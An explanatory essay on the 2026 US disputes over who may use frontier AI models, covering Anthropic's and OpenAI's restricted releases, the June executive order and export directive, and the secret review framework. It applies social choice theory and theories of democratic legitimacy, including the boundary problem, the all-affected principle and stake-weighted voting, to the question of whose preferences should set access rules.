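# Whose preferences set the access rules for powerful AI models: social choice and legitimacy

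## What is an access decision, and who made the main ones in 2026?

An access decision determines who may use an AI model, which of its capabilities they may use, and on what conditions. Makers of ordinary software seldom face such decisions because they sell to whoever pays, but makers of the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, do because the skill that helps a hospital find the holes in its network also helps an intruder find them. In 2026 a handful of these decisions became matters of national policy in the United States. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT series, built the models at issue. Nobody had agreed on criteria beforehand, so sometimes the companies chose their own users, and at other times officials in the White House or the Commerce Department chose for them or objected to a choice the company had already made.

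The problem of setting one rule for people who want different things is older than computing. Somebody must either choose whose preference prevails or find a way to combine them. Social choice theory, a field shared by economists, political scientists and philosophers, covers methods of combining preferences and includes proofs that no method can have certain attractive combinations of properties. Political philosophers separately ask who has the right to impose a rule on others.

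### The parts of an access rule

An access rule says who may use a model, with which capabilities and on what conditions. Written out in full, it has five parts.

- **Who.** The users may be everyone, everyone who pays, the organisations on a list, the citizens of one country, or only the developer's own staff.
- **Which capabilities.** A developer can refuse some requests and answer others, so two people may use the same model and get different things out of it. A filter might turn away a member of the public who asks for attack code and let a bank's security team through.
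- **Where.** This can mean the country in which the user sits, or the machines on which the model runs.
- **From when.** Many rules come in stages, with a government agency first, chosen companies some weeks later and the public last.
- **Under what monitoring.** The developer may or may not keep records of use, and somebody has to decide who reads them and what happens to a user who breaks the terms.

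Small changes to one part can matter a good deal. A rule that admits large banks in June and rural hospitals in July produces the same final list of users as one that admits both in June. But if the banks and hospitals run the same flawed software, the hospitals stay exposed for a month while the banks are patching.

Developers have four broad options, and three of them carry letters that recur from here on.

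| Option | What it means | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The developer keeps the model inside the company | Yes, by releasing it later |
| Vetted access (V) | Only approved organisations or persons may use the model, or its restricted capabilities | Yes, by closing their accounts |
| General access (G) | Anyone may use the model through the developer's service, with safeguards that block some uses | Yes, by shutting or narrowing the service |
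| Open weights (O) | The developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and change it | No |

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it behaves. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer cannot switch the model off, and anyone with the skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Under the other three options, the model stays on machines that the developer controls or can cut off. A company can therefore switch between V and G, but it cannot reverse a choice of O.

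Even so, reversibility is a matter of degree. Shutting down a service stops further use, but it does nothing about an attack program already written with the model's help, and it strands customers who built products on the service. Withholding a model has permanent effects too, since flaws that a defender could have found in the meantime stay open. A single model can also fall under two options at once, G for everyday work and V for its security skills.

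A stakeholder is any person or body that an access rule affects, so the rural hospital counts even if it has never opened an account. A preference profile is the list of every participant's ranking of the options. In one example profile, a developer ranks G first, then V, then O; a security agency ranks V first, then G, then O; and a volunteer who maintains free software ranks O first, then G, then V.

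An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns such a profile into one collective choice or ranking. Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and with these three rankings it picks G, which beats both V and O by two votes to one. Letting the agency decide is also an aggregation rule, and it picks V from the same rankings.

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others. It doesn't depend on whether the decision is correct or widely accepted. For example, an official who lacks authority doesn't gain it by imposing a sensible rule. It therefore matters who made each 2026 decision, on what stated grounds, and whom they consulted first.

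### Claude Mythos Preview: 50 organisations, and 70 more

Anthropic made the first big access decision of 2026 in April, when it announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to about 50 organisations, a clear case of V. The company said it limited access because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement caused alarm in both Silicon Valley and Washington. No law required Anthropic to ask permission or to hear outside views on which organisations should get access.

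Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. The White House opposed the plan, reportedly over computing capacity. A large model needs many specialised chips for each group of users it serves, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the government thought Anthropic had too few. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, and added that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more parties.

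So the two sides contradicted each other about how much spare capacity one company had, and outsiders could not check. The government was also a customer with its own interest in the capacity that 70 newcomers would use, since federal agencies were testing Mythos, as Axios reported. It had no formal role in choosing Mythos users, because the executive order that would give it one did not yet exist. Anthropic still described the expansion as something to work out with the government. It had reasons to stay on good terms, because it was in court with the Pentagon at the time over the military's use of its models.

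An objection like this can work without legal force if the company would rather avoid a dispute. This put the 70 organisations in the queue in a poor position, because nobody had issued a ruling that they could read or appeal against.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump established the formal role on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how they use their existing powers but cannot give them new ones. In the weeks before the signing, according to Axios, technology and cybersecurity companies and trade groups attended White House meetings that touched on these subjects.

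The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with access mainly in its third section. Section 3(a) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, then sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other federal security and science officials. The criterion for which models the government wants to see early is therefore secret by design, although officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

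Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, to be designed with AI developers in the same 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

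In the order's wording, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although many accounts describe a 30-day review before public release. The government gets access first, then the partners, then whoever the developer admits next. The order doesn't specify how long the partners have access before the developer can admit others.

Under the disclaimer in Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. NPR reasonably concluded that any binding regulation would have to come from Congress.

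Two passages outside section 3 also bear on access. In section 2(c) the president told officials to make it easier for state and local authorities, and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is a fairly specific preference about who should be served. Section 5(c), a standard clause in such orders, provides that the order creates no right that a party could enforce in court, so an organisation that fails to become a trusted partner cannot sue on the basis of the order.

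Federal offices and AI developers took part in designing the framework. Section 3 gives no role in that process to the developers' customers, Congress, the states or allied governments.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (9 July 2026) identified weak points in the voluntary structure. The president had left agencies to define the central term, "covered frontier model". There could be gaps if a major developer declined to take part, if the agencies drew the criteria narrowly, or if the review was too short to reveal the risks. The briefing also noted that the federal standards institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public reporting of the results.

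### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after the disclaimer, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive barring foreign nationals from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone worldwide.

The bar on foreign nationals led to a worldwide shutdown because an online service with a huge number of accounts generally does not know its users' citizenship. The only certain way for it to exclude all foreign nationals at once is to exclude all users. Nationality rules are familiar to firms that make, say, jet engines, because US export-control law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Those firms can apply such rules to their engineers because they know them by name.

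Anthropic had to act at once. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit filed on 1 September in a suit for government records, alleges that ninety minutes passed between the directive and the suspension. It also alleges that officials had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. No court has ruled on these allegations, but the Congressional Research Service also wrote that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

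The decision was based on national security, as applied through export controls. A weakness in the safeguards meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests reportedly triggered it. Whether that weakness was serious enough to justify closing the models to every user is a factual question about risk, and the ninety minutes left no time to ask anyone outside the two parties. Customers learned of the decision when the service stopped.

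The directive did not break the promise of 2 June as written. The order's disclaimer covers only what "this section" authorises, section 5(a) preserves any authority that an agency already has by law, and the bureau acted under a separate power. But a developer that had read on 2 June that there would be no mandatory permits found on 12 June that the government could close its product within two hours, which probably made the voluntary framework feel less voluntary. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine the suspension's effect on industry compliance.

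Access came back in stages. According to Protect Democracy, Mythos 5 returned first to a limited set of entities that government agencies had designated as trusted partners, and neither their names nor the criteria for choosing them became public. On 30 June the bureau lifted all export controls on both models. For Mythos 5, the whole sequence from withdrawal to the end of export controls took place within eighteen days. The complaint contains no official reason for the reversal.

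The episode also shows the value of being able to reverse an access decision. Officials could act within ninety minutes because the models ran on servers that Anthropic could shut down. If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, the same directive would have stopped the company's own service but not the copies that already existed elsewhere.

### OpenAI's turn

In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the next model in its series. According to Protect Democracy, OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to distribute its most advanced models only to partners that the government had vetted. The group makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes without first-hand knowledge, so it deserves less weight than the dated directive. Forlini (2026) gives it some support, reporting in Fortune that the government worked with OpenAI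 before GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July. If both accounts are right, the restriction on GPT-5.6 can't have lasted much more than two weeks. Protect Democracy could not give the terms of the agreement or the officials' reasons.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios in the spring that regulating by contract gives a huge amount of power to the agency that negotiated the contract, because its bargain becomes the de facto policy of the whole administration. She was discussing the Pentagon's contracts, but a private agreement about who may receive a model raises the same problem. Two parties sign it, and it affects every organisation that wanted the model and had no part in the negotiation.

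On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that section 2(d) of the June order called for, through which companies and agencies coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. It decides who hears early about flaws that the models find, though it is not an access rule. Protect Democracy complains that the White House did not name the companies taking part or disclose the terms of their participation.

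### A framework that nobody outside could read

The 60 days for the review framework ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, and the official said that the administration was also engaging with "many more" industry partners. On 4 August several large technology companies came to Washington to go over what Forlini called the current draft, which suggests that the official meant the framework was complete enough to show to the companies.

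Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but still not public. Forlini reported that the White House had no plan to release the text and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

Open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and a coalition from both left and right was asking for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Protect Democracy's short account of the lawsuit, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), describes the framework as a review of models whose code is not public. If that is accurate, the government would not examine O beforehand, even though O is the option that nobody can reverse. The order itself does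 not distinguish between models with public code and those without, and on 13 October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown.

### GPT-6 Astra: one model, several rules

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September with different rules for different users. On 1 September, it classed the model as its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities on its own scale of dangerous abilities, and said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later, the announcement *GPT-6 Astra* described a wider rollout that began with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT subscribers and customers using OpenAI's programming interface or a cloud provider were to follow over the coming days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen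 those safeguards through a programme named Daybreak.

In the letters used here, that is G for most of the model and V for its most dangerous part. It shows that the "which capabilities" part of a rule can ease a dispute, because a student who wants help with an essay and an official worried about attacks on the power grid are concerned with different capabilities. This works only as well as the refusals do, and a weakness in refusals had reportedly prompted the June directive. OpenAI drew the lines using its own threshold, and how much the federal review influenced them is not public.

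### The attempt to get the rules published

CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unreleased. On 6 October, two Democratic senators asked administration officials about industry's influence on it, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

Protect Democracy made the most determined effort to get the records. On 7 August it requested them from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal documents unless an exemption applies, and on 1 September it sued. By mid-September it had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies in GOLD EAGLE, the documents that identify the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, refused the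 entire request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September.

An agency that withholds records in such a case usually has to list them and give its reason for each. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), by the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of this list, based on the letter Protect Democracy had posted. The 30 records fill 60 pages, and even their bare descriptions are informative.

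One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government claims the national security exemption, among others, but that exemption covers only properly classified information. According to Protect Democracy, an official told reporters in August that the framework was not classified. Either someone classified all or part of the text afterwards, or the official spoke imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim.

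The government also withholds a 24 May draft executive order on AI security, which touches on discussions between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's legal advisers. It cites this draft as the record that covers the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE.

The remaining 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. They date from 25 June to 17 September. The earliest was sent five weeks before the date on the framework, while the export controls on Mythos 5 were still in force, so officials were approving users before the framework was finished. The government justifies the secrecy by saying that it derived the partners from confidential customer lists it had received. This suggests that the names came from the companies' own customers and the government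 then cleared them. A hospital that was not a customer of any of these companies would apparently never have been a candidate.

The framework was not known to have been published by early December. The review was still voluntary on 17 November, when Representative Josh Gottheimer argued for a mandatory one, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported. He and a Republican colleague had introduced a bill to require one a week earlier. A separate voluntary accord between the White House and six companies had led to talks about auditors and board committees. On 3 December, officials and companies set dates for those talks, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

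Public information about the government's own testing shrank over the same months. The Commerce Department's small centre for assessing AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would bend the findings to suit the administration or the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders had less official evidence at the end of the year than at the start for judging whether a model's risks justified a restriction.

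There are real arguments for some of this secrecy. A hostile state could use a published threshold for cyber capabilities to learn what the government can detect, and an attacker could use a published list of partners to choose whom to steal early access from. Protect Democracy partly agrees and says it does not want the classified benchmarks. But these arguments are much stronger for keeping test results and names secret than for keeping a procedure secret. A government can say which groups it heard, what it asked them and how it settled their disagreements without revealing how well a model breaks into computers.

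Nobody published a procedure in 2026 for weighing what the affected parties wanted. The seven pages of 31 July may contain one, and officials may have weighed competing interests carefully in meetings that left no public record. The decisions that became public were made separately, some by companies and some by officials, with no common procedure.

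## Who has a stake in access, and whose preferences should count?

Evidence of what the affected parties wanted comes from open letters, company statements and opinion polls, and it overrepresents organised groups. Microsoft, for example, can post a position on its website within a day, while a rural hospital rarely has one to publish.

### What the parties want

Frontier developers mostly want to choose their own release dates and to know in advance when a government might stop them. After the June directive closed its two newest models, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Its statement appears in *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), carried by the press-release service EIN Presswire. Developers also have to earn back what they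 spend on training. General access (G) brings in the most customers. Vetted access (V) brings in fewer but lowers the chance of a disaster linked to the company, and publishing the weights (O) lets competitors sell the same model. A developer can therefore rank these options differently from one model to the next.

Security agencies want to see a model before an adversary does and to be able to withdraw it, and V lets them do both. Their officials are also more likely to be blamed for allowing access than for denying it. If an attacker uses a model that an official let through, everybody will ask why, but hardly anyone will trace a break-in at a clinic to a security tool that the clinic never received. This probably makes agencies cautious even when caution leaves more vulnerabilities unfixed.

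People who defend computer networks want tools at least as good as the attackers' tools, and they want them first. Which access rule they prefer depends on when they would get access themselves. A large bank on the approved list gets a head start under V, while a community bank off the list would do better under G.

Independent researchers want to check developers' claims about their models. A researcher can send requests and read the answers through an online service. If she has the weights, she can also examine the model's internal workings, retrain it, and repeat her test next year on exactly the same model. This gives researchers a strong reason to prefer O, although those who only test whether a model refuses dangerous requests can manage with G.

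Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory. Their hospitals run much the same software as American hospitals and face the same attacks, but depend on a foreign company for the best tools and on that company's government for permission to use them. O protects such a government from being cut off by letting it keep a copy of the model, but also lets every criminal group that attacks its citizens have one. A country with a small cyber-defence service might well prefer V, so long as the vetting admits its own institutions.

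### The Open Weights letter

The fullest public case for O came on 24 July, in an open letter to US policymakers from a coalition that Fortune (2026) described as led by Nvidia and Microsoft. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) saw the letter as an attempt to head off government limits on open models. He thought concern about such limits was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5.

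Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes a partly economic case for open weights. Its signatories argue that startups, universities and public bodies can use open weights to build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They also say that customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid getting locked into one supplier, and that competition increases among model makers and among the firms that sell chips, computing services and applications.

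The rest concerns security. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They point to open-source software, where having many people inspect the code has often made it safer.

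That comparison is imperfect. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers can publish a repair, and most users want to install it. If an open model turns out to be good at writing attack code, its maintainers can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. The letter's security argument also depends on open models helping defenders more than attackers, and the letter contains no measurements of this. Its demand that policymakers avoid "premature restrictions" is modest, so a reader could agree with every paragraph of the letter and still want V for the most dangerous model of the year during its first six months.

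Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the non-profit Linux Foundation, and European companies such as Mistral and SAP. Anthropic is not on the list, nor is any hospital or water utility. Many signatories would gain from what they ask for. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on, and Amazon rents out the computers. These interests don't refute the signatories' arguments, but they make the 270 names weaker evidence than 270 independent judgements would be.

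### What pollsters asked the public

Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a poll of 1,002 registered voters conducted in May. In it, 54% said the technology industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility for regulating AI, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. Many respondents must have named more than one, since these figures total 144%. The margin of error is three points either way, so the poll doesn't establish that voters prefer industry to the federal government. Asked to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, 80% chose the public interest and 19% chose innovation.

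Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reported that 73% thought it more important for the United States to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

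The public doesn't seem to trust either companies or government to ensure that AI is used responsibly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from the same month, found that people wanted companies and government to manage AI together, and tended to think that companies would not manage it responsibly alone. But in May, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) had found that two-thirds of 2,064 adults thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use.

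None of these figures shows whether Americans prefer O, G or V. Someone who wants AI "developed safely" might want V because she fears attackers, or O because she distrusts the companies. The polls also surveyed only American adults or voters, so they don't measure the preferences of anyone else who might use the models or be harmed by their misuse.

### Values, beliefs about risk, and interests

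Two people can disagree about access for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what might settle the matter.

A security official who wants V and a signatory of the letter who wants O may both want fewer successful attacks but hold different beliefs about risk. The official expects published weights to help attackers more than defenders, and the signatory expects the opposite. Evidence could lead them to agree, whereas a vote would only show which belief is more popular.

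Suppose two people agree that publishing a certain model would let a thousand small firms build products they could not otherwise afford, and would lead to one more serious attack on a hospital each year. One thinks the benefit justifies the harm and the other does not. More evidence won't help because they disagree in their values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) was writing about which values to build into AI systems, but his answer also applies to access. He argues that nobody can work out what people ought to do just by studying what they already believe, and that people in a diverse society won't agree on one true morality. He therefore looks for fair ways of choosing principles that people with different moral views could all accept.

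Other disagreements arise from differing interests. A chip maker gains from O regardless of how the model affects hospitals, and a bank on the approved list may be happy for its competitors to wait. Parties can bargain over these interests. For instance, a government might pay for computing time for the small firms that V shuts out. Interests can also be legitimate grounds for a rule, and a patient's interest in a hospital that keeps working is one of the best reasons to have an access rule at all.

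Most real positions mix beliefs about risk, values and interests. One rough test is to ask a party what evidence would change its ranking. If the official would accept O after two years of good results for defenders, her ranking was based mainly on beliefs about risk. If no evidence would change it, it comes from her values or her agency's interests.

### How the list of voters changes the result

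Sorting the disagreements doesn't settle whose preferences count. Suppose a country's 100 citizens must choose between G and V for a new model, and 55 want G while 45 want V. The model will also affect 100 foreigners, of whom 30 want G and 70 want V, perhaps because they fear attacks and have few defenders.

| Who votes, and with what weight | For G | For V | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only, one vote each | 55 | 45 | G |
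| Citizens and foreigners, one vote each | 85 | 115 | V |
| Citizens only, with two votes for each supporter of V | 55 | 90 | V |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row of the table. The result reverses when the foreigners join the vote. It also reverses without them if the citizens who want V have twice as much at stake and their votes count double.

Much smaller changes would also let V win. If each foreign vote counted for a fraction *w* of a citizen's vote, V would win whenever 45 + 70*w* exceeded 55 + 30*w*, which happens when *w* is above a quarter. If only citizens voted, V would win if each of its supporters' votes counted as about 1.23 votes. Whoever draws up the list of voters or sets the weights can therefore decide a close question before anyone votes.

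### Baum's three problems

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, responded to proposals for an AI that would follow society's combined ethical views. He objected that society has many possible combined views, depending on how the designer settles three matters, which he calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

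Standing is the question of whose views are counted. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive, which gives standing to the passengers but not to the people who breathe its exhaust. A developer that sets its access rule by watching what customers buy similarly excludes non-customers, who may include a clinic that someone attacks with the model. Future people are harder to include because they can't answer a survey, yet an irreversible choice of O binds them more than any other option does. Baum suggests that someone alive now might act as their proxy, but this leaves open who would appoint the proxy.

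Measurement is the question of how to find out what those people want. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car would speed if it copied her driving, but not if it followed her views on how people ought to drive. The polls of 2026 have a similar problem, because a lobbyist could cite either of two different results as public opinion. When a Fox News poll made respondents choose between innovation and the public interest, only 19% put innovation first. A later poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC let people rate each goal separately, and about half called promoting innovation extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

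Aggregation means turning many answers into one. A majority vote ignores how much each person cares, while a method that counts strength of preference has to compare it between people. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. One person may insist that nobody should ever publish a model that can attack a hospital, and another that no government may ever forbid publication. If both claims had infinite weight, adding up the weights could not settle which should prevail.

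Baum adds that the people who set up the process must settle all three matters at the start, because the process itself can't. He concludes that social choice relieves designers of less moral responsibility than they might hope, and that it may be no better than choosing an ethical view directly. A critic could ask why a competent official shouldn't simply pick the access rule, since someone must make these choices anyway.

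Baum's own analysis provides much of the reply. An official who decides alone also answers the question of standing, by giving it to herself, and she still has to decide whether foreigners and future people matter. Her choices are harder to see than those made in an open process, where critics can at least find the list of voters and argue about it. They would have reason to, because people can manipulate the outcome by manipulating who counts, as Baum later argued in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*.

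### A vote cannot choose its own voters

Voting on who belongs on the list doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on who votes. Suppose the 100 citizens vote on whether to admit the 100 foreigners, and everyone knows how the foreigners lean. The 55 citizens who want G have reason to refuse, and the motion fails by 55 to 45. If the foreigners can also vote on the motion, all 100 of them support their own admission and it passes by 145 to 55. Each electorate votes to keep its own membership, so the citizens would need an earlier vote to choose between the two, with its own list of voters, and so on without end.

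Political theorists call this the boundary problem. F. G. Whelan argued that democratic theory cannot solve it, because a group must already exist before it can make decisions democratically (discussed in Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*). Electorates have usually grown when the people already in them decided to admit others. As Baum notes, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

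One answer to Whelan is that a principle can settle who should vote even if a vote cannot, just as we know without voting that a judge should not hear her own case. The two leading candidates are that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, or that everyone it binds should.

### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

The political philosopher Robert Goodin is the best-known defender of the all-affected principle, under which everyone whom a decision significantly affects should have a say in it. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) explains why national electorates once seemed to fit this principle. People who lived near one another dealt with one another more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty than with strangers, so location was a convenient stand-in for the relationships that mattered. Location now works much less well as a stand-in because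 states and companies routinely affect people on the other side of the world. A model that finds flaws in software used worldwide is a particularly clear example.

The common objection is that being affected by a decision often gives a person no say in it. The answer to a marriage proposal matters a great deal to the suitor, but he does not get a vote. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, takes this example from Robert Nozick and adds that candidates for a university post care more than anyone about who gets it, yet it would be absurd to put them on the hiring committee.

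Defenders reply that the principle applies only within the limits of individual and group rights, so the right to choose a spouse takes priority over it. A developer that defended releasing its own model on the same grounds would have a weaker case, because a hospital that suffers an attack loses something it had a right to, and a rejected suitor does not. The comparison with choosing a spouse works better for a developer that decides not to release, since most people have no prior claim to use someone else's model.

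Valentini isn't satisfied with the reply, because respecting all the rights usually leaves several ways of sharing out a decision, and the principle doesn't explain which is best. She thinks the principle works better as guidance on how to decide. Whoever makes the decision should normally consider the interests of the people it affects, even if those people don't vote.

It is also hard to know who will be affected before the decision is made. If the voters choose a short list under V, the main losers are the organisations left off it, but if they choose O, the losers could include anyone an attacker can reach. The safe course is to admit to the electorate everyone who might be affected by any of the options, which for a powerful model means nearly everyone. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* calls Goodin's expansive reading the only coherent one, but objects that the principle, expanded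 this far, can no longer draw boundaries between electorates, as it was originally meant to.

The all-subjected principle seems narrower. It gives a say only to people whom a decision binds, either because the state threatens them with sanctions or because it claims authority to give them orders. Citizens must obey a law or face punishment, while foreigners who only suffer its side effects need not obey it. But Goodin points out that the principle also includes some foreigners, since states claim the power to prosecute foreigners abroad for terrorism, piracy or counterfeiting the national currency. If being bound by a law entitles a person to help make it, those foreigners are entitled to a say too, at least on those laws.

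Valentini objects that people can rightly face coercion without having had a vote. If a stranger tries to enter her flat, the police may keep him out, and he has no right to a say in whether they do. The reply is that her right to the flat is clear, but many rights are open to reasonable dispute, so the people who will have to live with a ruling should help settle it. This reply fits access fairly well, since nobody has long-established rights to a frontier model. Valentini also argues that a decision can damage someone's autonomy as badly by removing options as by threatening punishment. The rural hospital is again a good example, because it doesn't get the tool even though nobody orders it to do anything.

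### Votes in proportion to stakes

Both principles determine who gets a say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people's power over any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to how well their life goes, so feeling strongly about the decision is not enough to give someone a stake. One vote each, which most people assume, is then a special case for decisions in which everyone has about the same at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that an ordinary national vote already uses unequal weights of one for each citizen and zero for everyone else.

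A short theorem supports weighting votes by what each person has at stake. Suppose people choose between two options, G and V. Let *I*(G) and *I*(V) measure how well a person fares under each, and let *f* be a function that rises more and more slowly, so that a given gain counts for more when it goes to somebody who has little. Each person votes for the option that is better for her, and the weight of her vote is the size of the gap between *f*(*I*(G)) and *f*(*I*(V)). The total weight for G minus the total for V then equals the sum of everyone's *f*(*I*(G)) minus the sum of everyone's *f*(*I*(V)). So the vote picks the option with the higher sum, which is the best option by that measure of the social good.

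For example, let *f* be the square root. A well-paid programmer would be at 121 points under G and 100 under V, so her weight is 11 − 10 = 1. A patient at a struggling clinic would be at 4 under G and 16 under V, so his weight is 4 − 2 = 2. Choosing G over V would lose him 12 points and gain her 21, but his vote counts twice as much as hers because he has so much less. If every supporter of V among the 100 citizens were like him and every supporter of G were like her, the result would be the last row of the table above.

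Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone who could measure stakes this well might still need a vote to find the best option, because the size of a stake is often known when its direction is not. An official can be fairly sure that an access rule matters a great deal to a hospital without knowing whether the hospital would prefer the early tools of V or the wider choice of G. A vote would show which it prefers.

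The more serious objection is that somebody has to assign the weights, and everyone has a motive to argue for a large one. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would derive stakes from a theory of justice rather than from people's own claims. A ransomware gang may care more than anybody about getting O, but a sensible theory of justice gives no weight to its interest in extortion. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also admit that their principle is a general guide rather than a ready-made method, and say that power needs to match stakes only roughly. That is a fair defence when stakes differ greatly, as between a hospital and a casual user of a chatbot, but it works less well in a close vote. Suppose 55 citizens support G and 45 support V. If an official puts the average stake of V's supporters at 1.2 times that of G's supporters, G wins. If she puts it at 1.3 times, V wins, yet no one can measure how well lives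 go precisely enough to choose between those two estimates.

In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare this scheme with an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among many decisions as they like. A clinic's director could then use most of hers on model access and have little left for planning disputes. This discourages people from exaggerating their stakes, and nobody has to measure those stakes. But the alternative requires the same voters to make a long series of decisions, and it gives someone with a lot at stake in all of them no more power than someone with little at stake in any.

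Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that knowledge should not earn extra votes. A security agency or a developer may understand a model far better than a hospital does, but that doesn't make it a good judge of the hospital's interests. Experts should influence decisions by persuading the people who vote.

### The June rule

The 12 June directive, which sorted users by nationality, was formally a licensing requirement, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said officials had not given it specific details of the national security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

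A rule can bar foreigners from using a model and still count their interests. Defenders of the nationality test therefore have to justify denying foreigners access and, separately, discounting their interests.

Nationality is a proxy for whether someone can safely use the models, much as location was once a proxy for close dealings. It has some value, since foreign intelligence services do employ foreigners. But it excluded a foreign engineer who worked for Anthropic while allowing access to an American criminal. Checking the user's employer and purpose would have taken longer than ninety minutes, but it would probably have assessed the risk better.

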